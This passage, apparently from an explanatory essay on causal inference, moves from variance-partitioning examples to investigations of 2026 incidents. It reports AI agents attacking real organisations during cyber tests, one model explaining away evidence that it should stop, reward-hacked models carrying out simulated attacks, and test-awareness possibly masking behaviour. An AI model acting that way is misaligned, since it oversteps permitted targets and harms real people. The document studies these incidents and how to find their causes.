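|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% |
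| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 5% | 47% | 47% |

The reward's share falls from 82 to 5 per cent, although its effect on each model has not changed. Richard Lewontin made this objection in 1974 in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes*, mainly against attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, he wrote, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick.

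Endler's guppies are a real case of this kind. Coarse gravel led to larger spots with predators and smaller spots without them, so gravel had no single effect on spot size.

Some causes do combine more simply. Suppose that a reward raises a behaviour from 10 to 20 per cent in one model and from 40 to 60 per cent in another. The increases differ in percentage points, but in both models the reward multiplies the odds of the behaviour by 2.25. A developer could reasonably guess that it would do the same in a third model. If the reward has a large effect in one model and none in the other, no change of scale can make the two effects equal.

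Counting separate cases is also legitimate. The *Adh* estimate that selection established about six of seven protein changes is such a count, since each change has its own history. Someone could similarly list a hundred of a chatbot's habits and count how many change when the reward changes. That share would be meaningful for that list, model and change of reward, but it would not show how much of any one habit the reward explains.

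### Investigating real incidents

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet and the testers had disabled some safety filters. Some agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs. The model was the same in all 43, so its training alone cannot explain why it took such actions in those nine.

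The model may have attacked because it thought the people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this possibility in simulated copies of the test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This suggests that mistaking the people for characters in a test was not its only reason for attacking, although the question itself may have made it think about the harm. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, so something peculiar to Anthropic's training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

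In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The researchers replayed parts of the records, changed one piece of information and let the model continue.

They found that different information mattered for different models. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. The table shows how often it continued to interact with the company's system:

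| Change to the record | Continued |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator not to proceed | 0% |

Most of the model's remaining activity after the notice was only reading. The model therefore seems to have acted partly because it mistakenly believed it had permission, and not because it doubted whether the company existed.

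At one decision point, Mythos 5 acknowledged that its surroundings might be real in about 11 per cent of replays, rising to 88 per cent when it had evidence that they were. It went ahead about 45 per cent of the time in both cases. Only an unambiguous statement that a system was on the public internet stopped it from taking the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

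Anthropic also tested whether the model continued because it had already begun. A reminder of the permitted targets made it stop 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40 per cent when three of the model's own turns followed. The researchers suspected that those turns created a kind of momentum. But the reminder was also further back in the text, which alone might have weakened its effect. Replacing the three turns with unrelated material of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations.

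All these replays changed what a finished model saw, so they identify causes of its actions but not of its character. Biologists make the same distinction. Showing a bird a stuffed owl can reveal what triggers its alarm call, but not how its species came to have the call.

Anthropic looked for causes in training by examining the records of earlier training and comparing different versions of the model. It focused on biased reasoning, in which the model explained away evidence that it should stop. Milder forms appeared in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reward-based fine-tuning and in 2.0 per cent late in the process. Because the rate had not risen, Anthropic doubted that training had directly rewarded the habit. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since some episodes could have strengthened the habit while others weakened it more. Retraining without the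 suspect episodes would be a better test.

The comparison of versions came closer to changing a single cause. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when it could not complete a task within the rules. It released the version without these exercises, which its employees found more usable. Later it compared the released model with one that had started from the same saved copy but trained on more of these exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where higher is worse, the saved copy averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the model with more exercises 2.8. Anthropic concluded that leaving the exercises out had been a mistake and had probably contributed to the released model's unusual behaviour.

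This is the best evidence in either investigation about a cause in training, but it has two weaknesses. The released version was also trained with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so the exercises may not have been the only difference. Anthropic also compared only one model of each kind. When it chose between the original two versions, it had judged the difference in their alignment scores to be within normal run-to-run variation. Repeating the training several times from the same saved copy would show how much of the later difference was chance.

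Reward hacking was another possible cause. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat, and the variant carried out a simulated attack in 38 per cent of runs. Eight ordinary models, including Mythos 5, never did. Training that encourages cheating can therefore produce such attacks, but the result does not show that such training caused Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic found no single root cause, and it reported no comparison that varied the architecture, the optimiser, the pretraining data or the seed.

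Newer models did better. In one simulated test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether such improvements come from better training or from awareness of being tested. Comparing these models cannot settle the question, because they differ in too many ways. Researchers would have to vary how easily a single model can recognise a test and check whether it still behaves well when it cannot recognise one.
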